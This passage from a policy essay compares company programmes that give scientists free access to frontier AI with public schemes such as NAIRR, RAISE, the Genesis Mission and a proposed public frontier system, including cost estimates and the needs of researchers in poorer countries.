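The main advantage of company programmes is speed. OpenAI enrolled 20,000 researchers in less than four months, which is probably less time than a public body would have needed to write the tender. The models it offered were near the frontier at the time.

The disadvantage is that the donor sets the terms and can change them. OpenAI let earlier recipients keep their original conditions, but a researcher who planned in August to apply for Pro could get only Plus by November. When a year of free Pro ends, a team of five would have to pay $12,000 a year to keep it, and by then the team may have built its methods around one company's software. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's push into research labs explained* describes the programme as part of a wider strategy to embed OpenAI's technology in scientific research. Companies have long given samples to future customers, and the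 scientists still benefit, but they should plan for the end of the free period.

The programme offers more confidentiality than an ordinary personal account, but not complete confidentiality. OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data by default, but it reserves the right to use application and account data to study how people use ChatGPT, according to the programme's help page, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. This may not reassure researchers who worry about a company learning what they are working on, given the dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's Codex sessions.

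In the July announcement, OpenAI wrote that it did not plan to choose science's problems or "try to solve them all ourselves". Less than six weeks later, it set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. A mathematician in the programme could therefore have a free subscription from OpenAI while the company's unreleased model solves her research problem before she does.

Dependence is most serious for people who study AI itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) asks whether universities can still test companies' claims without depending on those companies. A researcher who uses donated credits to look for faults in a model may need the same company to renew the credits. That gives her a reason to be careful about criticising it, even if no company ever withdraws an award over a critical paper. Many AI researchers also want the model's weights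 and training data, which OpenAI's programme does not provide, according to Axios. OpenAI says that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse.

Companies can reduce these problems by giving money to an independent body. OpenAI has contributed $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine and build on AI-produced results. This resembles what AGMAI requested, although it funds work on the results rather than access to the model that produced them.

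### Public computers and private models

The main American public scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. It gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and some access to models, and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed resources. In its first two and a half years, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). That is about one a day, compared with about 180 people a day in the first months of OpenAI's programme, although the subscriptions OpenAI provides do not allow people to train models.

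The pilot meets a need among AI researchers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic in the field could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four processors are enough for many experiments with small models, but not for running the largest open-weight models.

In 2025 the National Science Foundation invited bids to run an operations centre that would help turn the pilot into a lasting national service. A permanent staff could be most useful to institutions that have never applied for computing time. The same paper asks whether public programmes will reach researchers at poorer institutions, and whether they will know how to use them. An operations centre can provide training and a single place to apply, but it would still have to get access to any closed frontier model from the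 company that owns it.

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, relies more openly on companies. It aims to speed up discovery by combining AI with the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. Anthropic is committing $150 million to it over three years, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, and OpenAI's work on it counts toward the $250 million commitment. If all of Anthropic's contribution went on model use at list prices, at the five-person laboratory's rate of $7,800 per person a year, the $50 million a year would let about 6,400 people run agents daily, only about a sixth of the number of scientists who use the department's facilities.

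Europe's programme is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. In October 2026 the European Commission asked companies and charities to pledge models, computing time, software licences, data or training to it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. The first seven donors were the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, so RAISE cannot give scientists most of the strongest models from the initial pledges.

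The EU spends more on hardware. Its AI Factories are supercomputing centres for AI that support businesses as well as researchers. The Commission has also asked for bids to build up to seven much larger AI Gigafactories. Koukoulopoulos puts the public funding for these at up to €10 billion, which the EU expects to attract at least €20 billion more. He adds that Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to computing capacity under its own control, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers.

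All this hardware could run the best open-weight models for scientists who can't afford suitable machines. That would considerably help anyone who has confidential data or needs to keep one version of a model for years. It would not give them GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because only the companies that own those models have the weights. A company can, however, agree to put a closed model on a government machine. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its closed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three national laboratories. Other governments could ask for the same arrangement, although a company might refuse to let its weights leave the United States or might need official permission to send them abroad.

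### Researchers in poorer countries

Scientists in low-income countries have the most to gain from free access, since even a $20 plan can cost them a large share of their income. Some company programmes are open to them, but none of the main ones is designed for them. OpenAI's pilot had reached only 33 countries by November.

The public efforts aimed at poorer countries concentrate on hardware. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) names two new initiatives, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) and the ICTP Consortium for Scientific Computing (ICOMP), and recommends that public facilities have an explicit duty to serve developing countries. It also recommends that development banks and donors help pay for computing, with published eligibility rules and independent review. It focuses mainly on open-source AI that local institutions can adapt, which may be more useful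 than a frontier model for some purposes. For example, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds tools for African languages. Its members need data and computing time more than a stronger general-purpose chatbot.

But a physicist in Malawi may want the same AI access as a physicist in Munich, and a basic version would be cheap to provide. Sub-Saharan Africa probably has fewer than 100,000 full-time-equivalent researchers, so a year of ChatGPT Plus for all of them would cost less than $24 million at list price, a tenth of OpenAI's commitment. The company's target of 200,000 places would cover them all.

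Scientific publishers already do something similar through Research4Life, which gives institutions in more than 100 lower-income countries free or cheap access to journals. Eligibility depends on the country and the institution, so individual scientists do not have to compete. An AI company could copy this rule, although each new user would use some of its computing time.

### A national allocation

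In December 2025, OpenAI proposed that the US government set up a National Frontier AI Access Allocation. In *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*, a letter to the White House science office, Park (2025) argues that scientists need to work with advanced systems at scale and for long periods to learn to use them well. Without that opportunity, he writes, the learning will concentrate in a few rich institutions. He wants the government to treat AI use as a shared resource, like telescope time. Researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofit institutions would qualify. Access would be broad and easy to obtain, and would cover open-ended exploration as well as defined projects.

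The government could start such a scheme quickly because it would be buying an existing service. Park doesn't give the scheme's price or size, but list prices provide a rough guide. Daily agent work for 100,000 researchers, at $7,800 each, would cost $780 million a year. The government could negotiate a lower price, as in October, when Anthropic agreed to give American public bodies 40% off its API and some other products. The same discount would cut the cost to about $470 million, or roughly 5% of the National Science Foundation's annual budget. Fifty large searches at $1 million each would add $50 million.

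Most scientists would not run agents every day, so the actual cost could be far lower. Congress would probably still ask which grants to cut to pay for tokens. Many laboratories would benefit more from a student or a new microscope, which is an argument for giving researchers flexible money instead of AI vouchers.

OpenAI would also profit from its own proposal. In the same letter, it suggests that the government invest in or buy capacity from Stargate, the company's data centre project, and reserve part of it for public research. This commercial interest doesn't make the idea a bad one, but it makes the terms of the contract important. The government should let scientists choose among several companies' models and move their budgets when a better one appears. A buyer spending hundreds of millions of dollars could also demand terms that no individual professor can, such as continued access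 to old versions so that others can repeat an experiment. It might even get a share of computing time on unreleased models. Without that share, researchers could afford more use of released models, but the companies would keep the advantage of having better ones to themselves.

The scheme would exclude everyone outside the United States and anyone without an institution, including amateurs. If it used short applications and fixed budgets, it would suit staff at small colleges better than INCITE's four-month review does. They might still need their institution's permission to accept an award, as Lavinda did.

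### A public frontier system

Koukoulopoulos wants governments to run the service themselves. Every researcher would have free basic access to a frontier system through a chatbot and agents. Those who needed teams of agents or a lot of computing power would apply for them. He suggests that the EU and Canada build the service together, since both are already spending heavily on AI hardware and drawing closer politically.

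The two levels suit how scientists use AI, because only the expensive requests are worth having a referee review. If basic access cost $20 a month, like a commercial plan, providing it to the EU's 2 million researchers would cost about $480 million a year, between a quarter and a third of CERN's revenue. Companies already pay for many of those researchers' subscriptions, so a scheme limited to academics would be cheaper.

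Building a frontier model is much harder than paying to use one. The EU could afford to train one leading system out of its Gigafactory budget, but it would also have to hire people who know how to do it, at salaries that compete with OpenAI's, and repeat the effort as models improve every few months. Park says that Stargate alone will invest $500 billion over four years. All seven Gigafactories together would cost less than a tenth of that, including private money. A research facility would need only a fraction of Stargate's capacity, since most of that serves paying customers, but the difference suggests how hard it would be to keep a public model at the frontier.

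In *CERN for AI*, CFG, a European think tank, makes a more ambitious case for building European frontier models. It expects them to strengthen the economy and help Europe respond to threats such as cyberwarfare. These aims could attract money that science alone would not, but they would also give start-ups and defence ministries a claim on the computers researchers would use. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage supports the idea of a CERN for AI but thinks its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that accounts for the interests of companies and countries.

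CERN itself plans a narrower model, which could be as large and flexible as a language model but would learn from physical data, according to Duncombe (2026), in *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics*. In October it also formed a partnership with the French company Mistral to develop AI models, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*. Physicists have unique data and questions that companies have little reason to pursue, so a public laboratory may be the best place to build a physics model. Neither project shows that a public body could match Astra at general reasoning.

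The facility Koukoulopoulos proposes could open sooner if it began by running the strongest open-weight models on public computers. This would address three of his objections to private control. Scientists could keep sensitive data and unfinished ideas away from the companies, and the operator would have no need for spectacular announcements. His fourth objection, about a two-tier system, would remain because open-weight models still trail frontier models, perhaps by a lot in research mathematics.

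The facility could also buy access to closed models for the hardest projects, making it partly a European version of OpenAI's allocation. Reviewers could award commercial tokens to projects that needed them, and sensitive work could stay on public computers. This would provide less independence than Koukoulopoulos wants, but governments could set it up within a year or two without first building a frontier model.

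If only the EU and Canada paid for a public AI service, they might admit only their own researchers, and a scientist in Kenya would gain nothing. CERN admits thousands of physicists from non-member countries, mostly through collaborations to which the physicists' institutes contribute people or equipment. A public AI service would have less need of such contributions, so its founders would have to set aside computing time for poorer countries. Reserving 5% of the $480 million basic budget would cover another 100,000 people, about the number of researchers in sub-Saharan Africa.
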